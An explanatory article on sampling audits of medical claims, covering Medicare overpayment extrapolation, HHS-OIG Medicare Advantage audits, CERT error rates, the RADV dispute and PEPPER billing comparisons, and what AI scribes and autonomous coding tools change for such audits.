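# Sampling audits for AI-written records: what carries over from medical claims auditing

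## How record audits by sampling work, and what AI changes

In a sampling audit, reviewers read a small random sample of a large set of records and use it to estimate how much of the whole set is wrong. Insurers and government programs use these audits on medical claims, the bills that doctors and hospitals send for payment, because there are too many to read in full. The largest user in the United States is probably Medicare, the federal health insurance for people 65 and older and some younger disabled people. AI software now drafts many of the clinical notes behind these claims and assigns some of the billing codes. Whether sampling audits can also check this work depends on how the records are produced and what conclusions a sample can support.

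### From the visit to the payment

A patient sees a doctor about a sore knee and mentions in passing that her blood sugar has been high. The doctor makes notes during the visit and fills them out afterwards. Doctors have long had several ways to write these notes. ASPE, the policy research office of the US health department, lists typing, dictation, templates with ready-made options, and human scribes. A medical coder then reads the finished note and translates it into standard codes for the diagnoses and services. The codes go on a claim to the insurer, which pays according to them.

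A clinical note guides later care and also justifies the bill. Because documentation is used for billing, providers gain by documenting as completely as they can, according to *Administrative AI* (2026), the Peterson Health Technology Institute's report on a workshop it held with health systems, insurers and federal agencies.

AI enters this chain when the note is written and when it is coded, according to *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress. An AI scribe records the conversation between patient and clinician and drafts a summary for the clinician to review. Many coders already use software that suggests codes for their approval. Newer autonomous coding tools read the record and assign the codes on their own, and GAO thinks they could make human coders faster or replace them. If a provider uses both an AI scribe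 and autonomous coding, the clinician's review of the draft may be the only time a person checks the record before the insurer pays.

An error in the draft carries through to the claim. If the draft leaves out the remark about blood sugar, or turns "high" into "normal", the note will be wrong even though the coder codes it correctly. An auditor who compares the claim with the note will find that they agree.

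These tools appeal to clinicians because they save time. In one study that GAO cites, clinicians with AI scribes spent 20 percent less time on documentation, a saving of about two minutes per appointment. GAO reports that 28 percent of clinicians used AI for documentation or coding in 2026, up from 21 percent in 2024. Those figures come from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which asked physicians how they used AI in their practice and received 1,342 responses in 2026 and 1,183 in 2024. The physicians reported their own use, and the survey option covered billing codes, charts and visit notes together, so the figures don't separate scribes from coding tools. Another option, which included progress notes, rose from 20 to 30 percent, and some scribe users may have chosen only that one.

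Adoption looks much higher when counted by institution. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found an AI documentation tool at nearly two-thirds of the hospitals that run on Epic, a widely used electronic record system, and PHTI cites a survey in which every large health system had adopted one. But a hospital that has bought a scribe may still produce most of its notes without it. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) followed an academic health system that offered a scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians on January 15, 2025. By March 31, 20.1 percent of visit notes involved the scribe. This share of notes is what matters to an auditor, and surveys of doctors and hospitals do not supply it.

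### The vocabulary, on one example

Suppose a group of clinics billed 12,000 visits last quarter, and an auditor wants to know how many of the claims have a wrong code. The 12,000 claims are the universe, which means all the records the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about. Statistics textbooks often call this the "population".

Auditors draw a sample from a list, called the sampling frame, which often omits some of the records in the universe. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, sets the rules for the contractors who audit Medicare claims. CMS's *Updates of Chapters 4 and 8 in Publication (Pub.) 100-08* (2023) allows them to leave out claims that have already been reviewed, claims on which Medicare paid nothing, and claims with missing information. If this leaves 10,000 claims from a universe of 12,000, the rules explicitly state that the estimate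 covers the frame, so the audit supports no conclusion about the other 2,000. GAO's *Using Statistical Sampling* (1992), a handbook for its evaluators, calls this difference between universe and frame the sampling gap.

The sampling unit is what the auditor draws and reviews as one item. Here it is the claim, but it could also be one line of a claim or all of one patient's claims. For an AI scribe's output, it would naturally be a note. An error rate is meaningful only if the unit is clear, because a ten-line claim with one wrong code could count as one error in one claim or one error in ten lines.

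In a simple random sample, every unit in the frame has the same chance of selection. The auditor's software picks 400 of the 10,000 claims in the frame, and the reviewers find a wrong code in 40 of them. The sample's error rate of 10 percent is also the point estimate, or best single guess, for the frame. Extrapolation means applying the sample's result to the whole frame, which gives an estimated 1,000 wrong claims. Auditors can estimate overpayments the same way. If the clinics received an average of $60 too much on each of the 40 wrong claims, the overpayment is $2,400 for the sample, or $6 per sampled claim, and an estimated $60,000 for the frame. Amounts usually vary more than yes-or-no findings do, so a money estimate generally needs a larger sample than a rate, according to the GAO handbook.

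Another draw of 400 might have turned up 35 wrong claims, or 46. The confidence interval allows for this play of chance. For an error rate p in a sample of n units, the usual 95 percent interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

which here gives 10 percent plus or minus 2.9 percentage points, or from about 7.1 to 12.9 percent. In claims, that is roughly 710 to 1,290. The "95 percent" belongs to the method. The true rate in the frame is a fixed number, and about 95 of every 100 samples drawn in this way would produce an interval that contains it.

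In a stratified sample, the auditor divides the frame into groups, or strata, before drawing claims from each. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 claims are for the most expensive kinds of office visit and 8,000 are routine. The auditor draws 200 from each stratum and finds 52 wrong claims among the expensive ones (26 percent) and 12 among the routine ones (6 percent). Pooling the two gives 64 errors in 400 claims, or 16 percent, which is far too high for the frame because the expensive claims make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the frame. Weighting each rate by its stratum's share of the frame gives an estimate of 0.2 × 26 + 0.8 × 6 = 10 percent. In this case the interval is about as wide as before, but the auditor has 64 errors to correct instead of 40, and a separate error rate for the most expensive claims.

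### Why the universe hardly affects precision

The formula above contains the size of the sample and nothing about the size of the frame. The frame comes in only through a correction. When the sample is a noticeable part of the frame, the auditor multiplies the plus-or-minus figure by √((N − n) / N), where N is the number of units in the frame. The GAO handbook advises ignoring this factor when the sample is 5 percent of the population or less. For an error rate of 10 percent, the two formulas together give these plus-or-minus figures, in percentage points:

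| Claims in the frame | 100 reviewed | 400 reviewed | 1,600 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.85 | 2.88 | 1.35 |
| 100,000 | 5.88 | 2.93 | 1.46 |
| 10,000,000 | 5.88 | 2.94 | 1.47 |

With 400 reviews, making the sampling frame a thousand times larger widens the interval by 0.06 percentage points. Quadrupling the number of reviews cuts the interval roughly in half. Each review gives information about the share of wrong claims in the frame, and a given share means the same thing whether the frame holds a thousand claims or a million.

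The GAO handbook shows that a sample set at a fixed percentage of the whole, as many people expect a proper sample to be, can be too large or too small. Five percent of 131,000 records is about 6,500, more than the estimate needs, while 10 percent of 200 records is only 20, which may well be too few.

A health system whose AI scribe drafts ten times as many notes next year can estimate its overall error rate as precisely as it does now without adding reviewers. But 400 reviews give only one error rate, for all the notes together. An auditor who wants the same precision for each of 20 specialties needs to review 400 notes from each, or 8,000 in all. Separate error rates for each software release would likewise require 400 notes per release.

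### Four conditions

The GAO handbook distinguishes precision from accuracy with an example. Evaluators who want the average weight of the men on GAO's staff can make their estimate more precise by weighing more of them. But if the staff list is a year old or the scale is a pound off, the estimate will be wrong however many men they weigh. Confidence intervals account only for chance variation from sampling. To avoid other errors, a sampling audit depends on four conditions.

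The sampling frame has to be complete, or the auditor at least has to know what is missing from it. AI may make this harder because a claim does not have to show that software wrote the note or chose the codes. Requiring disclosure of AI use in coding is still only one of the proposals in the PHTI report.

Every unit also needs a known, nonzero chance of selection, though the chances can differ. In the stratified sample, an expensive claim had a one in ten chance and a routine claim had a one in forty chance, and the weights corrected for the difference. Autonomous coding may break the nonzero requirement if people review only the records that the software flags as doubtful, because mistakes in unflagged records then have no chance of selection.

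The reviewer must also be able to tell right from wrong. If reviewers miss half of the errors in the example, they will report an error rate of 5 percent instead of 10, and the interval around that estimate will still look narrow. AI may make errors harder for reviewers to catch. Brady (2026) reports in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that AI mistakes can be hard to detect, and GAO notes that some tools may keep no recording or transcript to check the note against.

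The last condition is that future records come from the same process as past ones. A sampling frame contains only existing records, so any conclusion about next month's records depends on this assumption. Doctors and coders change their habits too, but mostly slowly and one by one. AI may make the condition harder to meet because a vendor can change the model behind many hospitals' notes at once. In Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*, a spokesperson for Epic, which has 42 percent of the hospital market, describes rapidly advancing models and the use of a variety of them.

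### Three purposes

How much each condition matters depends on the audit's purpose. The GAO handbook, drawing on 1970 work by Ijiri and Kaplan, calls for an audit sample that represents the whole, finds as many errors as possible, includes the high-value items, and can't be predicted by managers. It adds that no single sample can do best on all four. For medical records, and for AI output in particular, it helps to distinguish three purposes.

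One purpose of an audit is to recover money. The claims are already closed, and the biller owes the same amount even if it replaces its coding system after the audit, so the fourth condition does not apply. The repayment demand must be fair to the biller, so Medicare's contractors usually ask for the lower limit of the confidence interval rather than the point estimate.

Estimating an error rate is a different task. A hospital may need the estimate to decide whether its AI scribe is good enough to keep, or whether a coding tool can work without human coders. A deliberately low estimate would be a mistake here, and the upper limit deserves at least as much attention. In the example, the hospital would have to be able to accept an error rate of 12.9 percent. The decision also concerns notes not yet written, so all four conditions apply.

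The third purpose is to catch a dangerous failure early, and a sample that serves the other two well can be nearly useless for it. If ten of 10,000 AI-drafted notes omit a serious drug allergy, a random sample of 400 will miss all ten about two times in three (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66), even though the estimate of the overall error rate will look sound. GAO's handbook describes a separate method for such cases, discovery sampling, in which the auditor decides what failure rate would be intolerable and makes the sample large enough that, at that rate, it would very probably contain at least one failure. Reviewers can also concentrate on the notes where a failure would do the most harm, even if the sample then no longer represents all the notes. They also need the result soon. A quarterly audit is quick enough to reclaim an overpayment, but by then clinicians may have relied on the faulty notes for three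 months.

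## Medicare claims audits: estimating overpayments from a sample

Medicare's contractors can review 100 of a clinic's 20,000 claims and demand repayment of the overpayment they estimate for all 20,000. CMS's instructions for doing this are in chapter 8 of its Medicare Program Integrity Manual. *Guidance Regarding the Use of Statistical Sampling for Overpayment Estimation* (2019) updated all of the chapter's sampling sections. CMS revised several of them in January 2023 and made further changes that April, mostly to the wording. The instructions are guidance, which lacks the force of law unless a statute authorizes it or a contract includes it. The contractors must follow them because their contracts require it.

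### When a contractor may extrapolate

By law, a contractor may extrapolate only if there is a "sustained or high level of payment error" or if a documented attempt to educate the biller failed to correct the problem. Having too many claims to read is not enough. CMS lists evidence that can establish a high level of error: an error rate that is high compared with those of similar providers, a history of the same problem, information from law enforcement, accusations by current or former employees, and earlier government audits. A contractor with no such evidence must consult CMS before it draws a sample. Congress has barred appeals against a finding that the error level is high enough, so a biller has to contest the decisions on individual claims or the way the contractor sampled them.

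These billers were under suspicion before auditors sampled their claims, so their error rates are a poor guide to billers in general. A hospital that wants to monitor an AI scribe has to sample ordinary notes before there is any sign of trouble. Otherwise, it has no normal error rate for comparison.

CMS also asks contractors to weigh sampling against a claim-by-claim review, considering the number of claims, the money at stake and the cost. With CMS's approval, a contractor can sometimes skip both and establish an overpayment from billing data alone. This option may become more important with AI. If a coding tool attaches the same impermissible code to every visit that uses one template, a database search can list all the affected claims, so no estimate is needed. Sampling is still the way to find errors that leave no pattern in the billing data, such as a diagnosis that the patient never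 had.

### Drawing and reviewing the claims

The contractor first defines the universe, which for a doctor's claims is every claim Medicare paid, in full or in part, for the services and period under review. CMS gives the example of a review of one physician's laboratory and other diagnostic tests over three months. The contractor then builds the sampling frame from the universe, leaving out the kinds of claims described earlier.

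The contractor also chooses the sampling unit, which can be one of the units described earlier or everything billed for one day of treatment. If the unit is the patient, the reviewer can compare that patient's claims and notice, for example, two bills for one service. But those claims then enter the sample together, so the contractor has to measure how much the results vary between patients rather than between claims.

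Whatever the sampling unit, the contractor must draw a probability sample. Under CMS's definition, it must be possible in principle to list every sample the procedure might select, with its probability, and every unit must have a known, nonzero chance of selection. The contractor must keep the sampling frame and any random numbers it used so that an appeals judge or the biller's statistician can repeat the draw.

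CMS sets no minimum sample size. If the contractor defines the frame properly, draws at random, measures correctly and uses the right formula, CMS regards the result as valid at any sample size, though a smaller sample gives a wider confidence interval. Lawyers and statisticians who work for providers are more critical. *The Evolution of the Medicare Program Integrity Manual*, an article from the trade publication ICD10monitor, reports that statistical experts on the providers' side are almost uniformly horrified by the auditors' work, and that some extrapolations are large enough to bankrupt a provider. Those experts work for one side of the dispute, but CMS's statement covers only audits that meet all of its conditions, and the parties usually disagree about whether a particular audit met them.

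An overpayment estimate from a random sample of single claims is valid even if the claims resemble each other, as claims from one clinic do. Some statistical formulas assume independent observations, but CMS explains that the overpayment on each claim is a fixed amount, although unknown until the review, and that the randomness comes entirely from the draw. This bears directly on AI, because one fault can produce many similar errors. Suppose that one faulty template put a wrong code on 2,000 of 20,000 claims. A random sample of 100 would contain about ten of them, and the formula would work as well as if 2,000 separate slips had caused the errors. A shared cause therefore does not invalidate a repayment audit of closed claims, unless the auditor draws claims in groups and ignores the grouping. It is also a problem if the auditor uses the result to predict errors in claims that a later software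 release will code.

The reviewers then compare each sampled claim with the medical record, and the contractor enters one number for it:

- If Medicare paid too much, the contractor enters the excess.
- If Medicare paid too little, it enters the shortfall as a negative overpayment, which reduces the total.
- If the provider doesn't send the record, the contractor treats the payment as improper.
- If the provider was without fault under the Social Security Act, or the Act waives its liability, the contractor enters zero.

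The rule on missing records places the burden of proof on the provider. This makes sense for a payer, because otherwise a provider could avoid repayment by losing its worst files. But the resulting "error rate" combines wrong claims with claims that nobody could check. A hospital that wants to know how often its AI tool errs should count the two separately.

### From 100 claims to a demand

Suppose a contractor draws 100 claims at random from a frame of 20,000. The average overpayment is $42 per claim, counting correct claims as zero. The standard deviation, which measures how widely individual overpayments spread around the average, is $130. This could happen if 90 claims were correct and ten were overpaid by about $420 each.

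The point estimate is 20,000 × $42 = $840,000. In most situations, though, CMS wants contractors to demand the lower limit of a one-sided 90 percent confidence interval. To find it, the contractor first calculates the standard error, or how much the average would typically vary from one sample to another:

$130 / √100 = $13

For a sample of 100, the one-sided 90 percent limit lies 1.29 standard errors below the average:

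$42 − 1.29 × $13 = $25.23 per claim

Multiplying this by 20,000 gives a demand of about $505,000. "One-sided" means that the whole 10 percent risk is the risk of demanding too much. If contractors repeated this audit many times with new samples, about 90 percent of the demands should fall below the true overpayment.

The clinic therefore keeps about $335,000 that it probably owes, because the contractor's estimate is imprecise. With the same average and spread, the demand depends on the number of reviews as follows:

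| Claims reviewed | Standard error per claim | Lower limit per claim | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $23.73 | $10.87 | $217,000 |
| 100 | $13.00 | $25.23 | $505,000 |
| 400 | $6.50 | $33.66 | $673,000 |

Reviewing 400 claims instead of 100 raises the demand by about $168,000, or $560 for each additional claim. The party that chooses the sample size can therefore demand less when the sample is small. However, CMS lets contractors demand the full point estimate when precision is high and there are sound statistical reasons.

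Each of the 100 sampled claims in such an audit represents 200 in the frame, so a reviewer who wrongly denies $420 on one claim adds $84,000 to the point estimate. A missing record for a $150 claim adds $30,000. This is why providers appeal individual claims even when they don't dispute the statistics.

The demand letter must describe the universe, frame, unit, selection procedure and formula, and list the overpayment or underpayment on every reviewed claim. If an appeals judge rejects the sampling method, the contractor may be able to correct the error and recalculate. It can also collect only the overpayments found in the sampled claims and start a new review that excludes those claims, or sample the same period again using a valid method.

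### When 90 percent is not 90 percent

CMS concedes that it "may not be feasible to guarantee 90 percent coverage in all circumstances". The standard formula assumes that the averages of repeated samples follow a bell curve, and that the spread within one sample gives a good estimate of the uncertainty. Overpayments fit these assumptions badly because most claims in an ordinary sampling frame have no overpayment and a few have a large one.

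The direction of the resulting error depends on how common overpayments are. When they are rare, a sample that happens to include too many of them has a high average but also a wide spread, which reduces the lower limit and protects the provider. When nearly every claim is wrong, a sample that happens to include almost no correct claims has too high an average and very little spread, so the lower limit is also too high.

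Suppose that all wrong claims have the same overpayment and that the contractor reviews 30 claims. If 10 percent of the claims in the frame are wrong, the demand will exceed the true overpayment in about 7 of 100 audits, fewer than the nominal 10. If 90 percent are wrong, it will do so in about 18 of 100. With 100 claims reviewed, the figures are about 7 and 12. Contractors extrapolate mainly where they already suspect high error rates, so the 90 percent case is realistic. A few large underpayments can also make excessive demands more frequent, because most samples will miss them.

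CMS considers the standard methods "generally appropriate", and larger samples reduce the problem. CMS also caps the demand at what Medicare paid for the claims in the frame. Without the cap, a demand could exceed that amount when nearly every claim is wrong and the sampled claims happen to cost more than the rest. The cap doesn't make the 90 percent figure any less approximate. For upper limits, rare errors are instead the harder case.

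### The Inspector General's audits of private plans

About half of Medicare's beneficiaries belong to Medicare Advantage, in which CMS pays private insurers a monthly amount per member to provide coverage. CMS paid these plans $466.7 billion in 2023, or 45 percent of all Medicare payments, according to *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes* (2025), an audit of a Humana plan in Louisiana by the health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS-OIG).

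The payment for a member is a base rate multiplied by a risk score, which rises with certain diagnoses. A diagnosis recorded in one year raises payments throughout the next year. The auditors therefore check whether the medical record supports the diagnosis. An unsupported diagnosis means an overpayment, even if the doctor delivered and billed every service correctly.

For the Humana audit, HHS-OIG used data mining and discussions with medical professionals to pick eight groups of diagnoses that doctors' offices and plans often get wrong. Each group is defined by a pattern that suggests an error. A member enters the stroke group, for example, if a single physician claim reports an acute stroke in the year and no hospital claim does. The right code is then usually "history of stroke", which doesn't increase the payment. Members in the embolism group had a diagnosed blood clot but no blood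 thinner. Members in the lung cancer group had the diagnosis on one claim and no surgery, radiation or chemotherapy within six months of it.

HHS-OIG sampled 240 enrollee-years (one member in one payment year) from 2017 and 2018, an average of 30 per group. In 218 of them, or 91 percent, the records did not support the diagnosis. The overpayments in the sample came to $553,049, and HHS-OIG estimated that Humana had received at least $10.5 million too much. HHS-OIG recommended recovering only $5.5 million, because federal regulations allow extrapolated recoveries only from 2018 onward.

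"At least" means the figure is a lower limit. HHS-OIG usually uses the lower end of a two-sided 90 percent interval, which should fall below the true total 95 percent of the time. In the example of 20,000 claims, this would lower the figure from $505,000 to about $408,000. Humana still objected to the interval. It also disputed how HHS-OIG had counted underpayments and chosen the high-risk codes, as well as the findings for 24 enrollee-years. Even if Humana were right about all 24, at least 194 of the 240 cases, or 81 percent, would still be unsupported.

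Readers can infer almost nothing about Humana's coding as a whole from the 91 percent rate, because the sampling frame contained only members whose data already looked suspicious. The plan had 142,921 members at the end of 2018 and received about $3 billion over the two years. The estimated overpayment is about a third of one percent of that. HHS-OIG looked at eight kinds of error, so the total from all kinds could be much larger, but it can't be estimated from this sample. Aetna's spokesperson made the same point about an audit of its own plan, telling Becker's in *OIG audits Humana, Aetna for Medicare Advantage overpayments* that the audit used highly targeted samples and did not set out to analyze the company's overall compliance.

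The larger audits of September 2026 need the same caution. HHS-OIG's *What's New* (2026) lists reports on HumanaChoice and UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin, both in the series on specific diagnosis codes. *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that the two plans together overcharged the government by almost $180 million in 2020 and 2021. *Minnesota-based UnitedHealthcare overbilled Medicaid by $47 million* (Cathell, 2026), whose headline should say Medicare, attributes at least $46.9 million of that to UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin, which leaves roughly $130 million for HumanaChoice. An audit of Gateway Health Plan, published in March 2026, found a much smaller overpayment using a slightly larger sample than the one in Louisiana. HHS-OIG sampled 286 enrollee-years from 2018 and 2019 and estimated net overpayments of at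 least $4.3 million, according to RISE Health's *OIG audit*. The amount overpaid depends mostly on how many members fit the suspicious patterns, while sample size mainly affects how precise the estimate is.

A different frame can make the same industry look nearly faultless. In *UnitedHealth*, Becker's reports on a review, paid for by UnitedHealth, in which medical records supported 97 percent of the diagnoses from the company's home visits. The reviewers could not confirm 17 diagnoses from the visit records, so the company searched the patients' wider histories, and the reviewers then accepted 12 of the 17. Searching further is a reasonable way to learn whether a patient has the disease, but rechecking only the diagnoses that failed can raise the percentage supported and never lower it. A fair estimate would also recheck some of the diagnoses that passed.

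In audits of AI scribes, too, the error rate depends on which notes are sampled. A vendor that samples from all its notes could report 3 percent, and a regulator that samples only from notes with a suspicious diagnosis could report 91 percent. Both figures could be accurate for the notes they were drawn from.

### National error rates

Medicare needs samples that represent the whole program to estimate how much of its spending is improper. For traditional Medicare, where the government pays providers directly, the Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT) program draws a stratified random sample of claims from across the country and requests the medical records behind them. In recent years, it has sampled about 37,500 claims a year. CMS estimated that 7.66 percent of traditional Medicare payments, or about $31.7 billion, were improper in fiscal 2024.

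The law defines an improper payment as one that should not have been made or that was for the wrong amount, so it need not be fraudulent (HHS-OIG, *Department of Health and Human Services Met Many Requirements*, 2026). Underpayments therefore add to the error rate, whereas in a repayment audit they reduce the amount the provider owes. If Medicare pays $60 too much on one claim and $60 too little on another, the provider owes nothing in a repayment audit, but an error-rate study counts $120 in improper payments. Anyone testing an AI coder should likewise add the two kinds of error together, because a tool that overcodes in half its mistakes and undercodes in the other half could have a net overpayment of zero and still be unreliable.

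The CERT rate also depends heavily on paperwork. CMS has separate CERT procedures for providers that don't respond to a request for records and for those whose response is insufficient, and it revised both in *Revisions to Chapter 12 (The Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT) Program)* (2026). Because reviewers check claims only against the record, an AI scribe could lower the CERT rate by writing fuller notes, whether or not the added statements are true.

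Medicare Advantage's estimated national improper payment rate was 6.09 percent in fiscal 2025, up from 5.61 percent the year before, according to HHS-OIG's report on the health department's compliance. This rate is a share of dollars across the program, so it isn't directly comparable with the 91 percent of enrollee-years in Louisiana, but it is the better guide to how much of the program's money is paid improperly. The department set its "reduction target" for 2026 at 6.43 percent, which is higher than the 2025 rate.

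National samples are of little use for finding problems at one provider, because they spread tens of thousands of claims over the whole country and most clinics contribute one claim or none. CERT also can't measure the error rate for AI-written records unless the claims or the records show which records AI wrote.

### The dispute over RADV

Risk adjustment data validation, or RADV, is CMS's program for auditing the diagnoses that Medicare Advantage plans submit. CMS selects members and requires the plan to produce a medical record that supports each diagnosis behind the payment. For years it collected only the overpayments it found for the sampled members. In a 2023 rule it decided to extrapolate, starting with payments for 2018, and it expected to collect $4.7 billion over ten years. The rule let CMS use any statistically valid method that suited the audit, rather than fixing a sampling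 design.

Insurers accept in principle that CMS may audit them, but object mainly to the standard of comparison. CMS sets the payment for each diagnosis using the costs of patients in traditional Medicare, and the diagnosis codes in that data also contain errors.

Suppose that 100 patients in traditional Medicare have a diabetes code, but ten of them do not have diabetes. The 90 who do cost an extra $2,000 each, and the other ten cost nothing extra. The average extra cost per coded patient is $1,800, so CMS pays plans $1,800 for each diabetes code. A plan with the same error rate receives $180,000 for 100 codes, which equals the extra cost of its 90 patients with diabetes. If CMS then audits the plan and takes back $1,800 for each of the ten false codes, the plan has $162,000 to cover $180,000 in extra costs.

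The insurers therefore want CMS to subtract the error rate of traditional Medicare before it demands money. They cite a legal requirement of "actuarial equivalence" between the payments and the expected costs in traditional Medicare. Their arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that patients with unsupported codes don't have the disease. If most of them do have it and their doctors documented it poorly, they cost about as much as patients with supported codes. The price of the code is then roughly right, and the case for subtracting the error rate is weak. When CMS proposed the rule in 2018, it relied on a study that found no such bias against the plans. In the final rule, it instead made the legal argument that actuarial equivalence does not apply to the recovery of overpayments.

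Humana sued in 2023, and in September 2025 a federal judge in Texas vacated the rule because of this switch. The court found that the public had no proper chance to comment on the new reasoning. It did not find that extrapolation was unfair or that the statistics were wrong. The government appealed. Its *Defendants Opening Brief* (2026) contends that a final rule need only be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal and that the proposal gave sufficient notice. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, replies in its *Amicus Brief* (2026) that nobody could comment on a decision to reject actuarial equivalence as a matter of law. The law firm WilmerHale expects the litigation to affect CMS's authority to extrapolate, according to its analysis of the Louisiana audit, *OIG Audit of Humana Medicare Advantage Contract Underscores Continued Scrutiny* (2025).

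CMS proposed new changes to RADV on November 16, 2026, as part of a larger package against fraud and improper payments. It estimates that the changes would bring in about $9 billion per payment year on average, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). That is nearly twice what it had expected from the 2023 rule over a decade, and about 2 percent of what it paid the plans in 2023. The rule is not final, and CMS is taking comments until January 19, 2027. A new round of comments could fix the procedural fault that the Texas court found, but it would not settle whether plans deserve an allowance for errors in traditional Medicare.

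In May 2025 CMS announced that it would audit every eligible Medicare Advantage plan each year, increase its number of coders from 40 to about 2,000, and use software to flag unsupported diagnoses for the coders to verify. UnitedHealth Group welcomed the changes in *Support for CMS Medicare Advantage Audit Enhancements* (2025) and called for "an accurate methodology" and the appropriate use of advanced technology.

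If coders verify only the diagnoses that the software flags, the unsupported ones it misses can't be selected, and an overpayment estimate extrapolated from the coders' findings will be too low. CMS could estimate the shortfall by also giving the coders a random sample of unflagged diagnoses.

The dispute over the right comparison also applies to AI coding. An auditor can hold a tool to a standard of no errors, or to the error rate of the human coders whose work helped set the prices. The human rate is the natural comparison for deciding whether to adopt the tool. For repayment, CMS holds that a payment the record doesn't support is an overpayment, however common such errors are.

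### When a provider finds its own errors

Hospitals that audit their AI tools will find overpayments. Under the Affordable Care Act, a provider must report and return a Medicare overpayment within 60 days of identifying it. Since January 2025, CMS's regulations have treated an overpayment as identified once the provider knowingly receives or keeps it. "Knowingly" has the same meaning as in the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. It covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and does not require intent to defraud.

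If a provider has identified some overpayments and begins a timely, good-faith investigation into related ones, the regulations suspend the 60-day repayment deadline for up to 180 days. The obligation to repay covers overpayments received in the previous six years. The provider may estimate the total from a sample, but it has to explain its method when it returns the money.

Suppose a hospital reviews 100 of the 20,000 claims its autonomous coding software produced last year and finds ten overpaid. It then has good reason to think that about 2,000 more were overpaid, so repaying only the $4,200 for those ten would be risky. What it should do next depends on the cause. If the ten errors have nothing in common, the hospital will probably need a larger sample and an extrapolation. If all ten came from one rule in one release, it may be able to find every affected claim by search, provided it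 knows which release coded each claim and when each release went into use. Without those records, it may have to examine up to six years of claims to find out when the problem began.

When coding is automated, a confirmed flaw in a software release also puts the hospital on notice about all the claims that the release has coded in the same way, and about those it will code later. A hospital that keeps submitting such claims after the discovery can hardly maintain that the errors are innocent. With human coders, a mistake by one is only weak evidence about the work of the others.

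Liability under the False Claims Act can be far larger than the overpayment. The law imposes triple damages plus a penalty for each false claim, currently more than $14,000. If the hospital knowingly kept the whole estimated overpayment of $840,000, triple damages would be about $2.5 million. Penalties on 2,000 claims could in theory add at least $28 million, though most cases settle for much less. A flawed coding tool is likely to produce many small errors, which make the penalties large relative to the overpayment.

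A provider that suspects it has broken the law can also disclose this to HHS-OIG, and usually pays a lower multiple of the damages if it does. The 2021 version of the disclosure protocol required a sample of at least 100 items and used the point estimate. Using the figures above, the hospital would start from $840,000, while a contractor auditing the same claims would normally demand $505,000. HHS-OIG updated the protocol in October 2026, and CMS's November proposal contains new requirements for returning overpayments, according to *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud* (Vaidya, 2026).

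These rules give providers a reason not to audit their claims, since an audit that finds nothing takes only the reviewers' time, while one that finds errors starts a deadline. But the law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. A hospital that lets software submit thousands of claims a week and never checks a sample would have trouble explaining that choice if the claims turned out to be wrong.

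## Billing comparisons: PEPPER and the rise in coding after AI adoption

Medicare can also look for billing problems without opening a medical record. Every claim carries codes, so CMS can count how often each hospital uses the better-paid ones and compare the counts across hospitals. The comparison covers all of a hospital's claims rather than a sample and needs no reviewers, but it can't show whether a patient had the disease listed on the claim.

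CMS sends each hospital its billing results in PEPPER, the Program for Evaluating Payment Patterns Electronic Report. In principle, similar billing counts could show how an AI tool changes billing. Insurers have already used such counts to argue that AI coding has cost them close to a billion dollars.

### How PEPPER works

For most inpatient stays, Medicare pays a fixed amount that depends on the patient's diagnosis-related group, or DRG. The main diagnosis and any operation determine the group, and many groups have two or three payment tiers. A single secondary diagnosis can raise the payment for the whole stay by moving it up a tier if the diagnosis is on Medicare's list of complications and comorbidities (CCs), or to the top tier if it is a major one (an MCC).

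PEPPER tracks "target areas", types of stay or service that CMS considers prone to improper payment. Most are measured as a ratio of two counts. The 2017 edition of TMF Health Quality Institute's *Short-term Acute Care Program for Evaluating Payment Patterns Electronic Report User's Guide* defines one that divides medical stays with a CC or MCC by all medical stays in groups with CC or MCC tiers. Another divides stays coded as septicemia, a dangerous infection of the blood, by those stays plus the ones coded as kidney and urinary tract infections, because corrected septicemia claims are often recoded as the latter.

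The report then ranks the hospital's percentage against those of hospitals nationwide, in its Medicare contractor's region and in its state. A hospital at or above the 80th percentile is a high outlier. In target areas about coding, a hospital at or below the 20th percentile is a low outlier, which may mean it codes too little. CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions* on PEPPER tells hospitals to consider the national comparison first and the state comparison last, because the state has the fewest hospitals.

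These limits involve no test of statistical significance. In each target area, about a fifth of hospitals are high outliers, whether hospitals as a whole code well or badly. The 2017 guide has more than 20 target areas. If results in different areas were unrelated, only about one hospital in 100 would have no high outlier results.

Chance matters most at small hospitals. Suppose the 80th percentile is 22 percent and a hospital's long-run rate is 15 percent. With 300 stays in a quarter, the hospital would reach 22 percent by chance less than once in 1,000 quarters. With 60 stays, it would do so about six times in 100. CMS hides any count below 11 to protect patients' privacy. The hospital with 60 stays would typically have a count of nine, so a typical quarter would appear blank, but a quarter that reached 14 by chance would appear as a high outlier.

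A sample report in Brundage Group's *Short-term Acute Care Hospital PEPPER* (2026) shows how a hospital would use the results. In the spring quarter of 2025, 79 of the hospital's 317 surgical stays (24.9 percent) lasted a day or less, above the national 80th percentile of 22.0 percent. Short stays attract attention because some of the patients may not have needed admission. The report recommends that a high outlier review a sample of the records, so the comparison leads to an audit like those described earlier.

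Over the latest four quarters, the hospital discharged 70 percent of its patients in one group of catheter-based heart valve replacements within a day, compared with 49 percent in its region. The difference may have a harmless explanation, such as a heart team that gets patients home sooner, but the hospital may also be admitting patients it could treat without admission.

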